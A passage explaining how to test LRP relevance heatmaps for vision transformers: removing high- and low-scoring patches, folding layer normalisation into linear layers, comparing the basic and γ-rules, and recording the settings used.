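Summing the 768 pixel scores in each patch (16 × 16 pixels in three colours) gives one score per patch. The third check could then remove the five patches with the highest scores, the five with the most negative scores and five random ones. If the software subtracts the average colour from every pixel, filling a patch with that colour sets its inputs to zero. This suits LRP, which assigns no relevance to an input of zero. One can also leave out a patch's token, because a transformer accepts sequences of different lengths.

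The next two checks are to compute a heatmap for a second class and one with random weights in the last block. The final check is to merge the learned scale and shift of each layer normalisation into the linear layer that follows, then recompute the heatmap. The pixel scores should stay the same under the basic rule, apart from rounding. They may change under the γ-rule, because merging can change the signs of weights and moves some relevance to the biases. If the change is large enough to alter the conclusion, the basic rule or IG is a safer choice.

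If the two LRP versions disagree, removing patches is a better test than checking the sum, because AttnLRP isn't meant to match the total. Either way, the heatmap should come with a record of its settings. Sarpong and Commey group the choices behind heatmap methods under five headings: what an absent input means, the reference point, the path, how the inputs are altered, and what the method conserves. Here, the record would include the rule for each operation, the value of γ, the treatment of biases and the library version.
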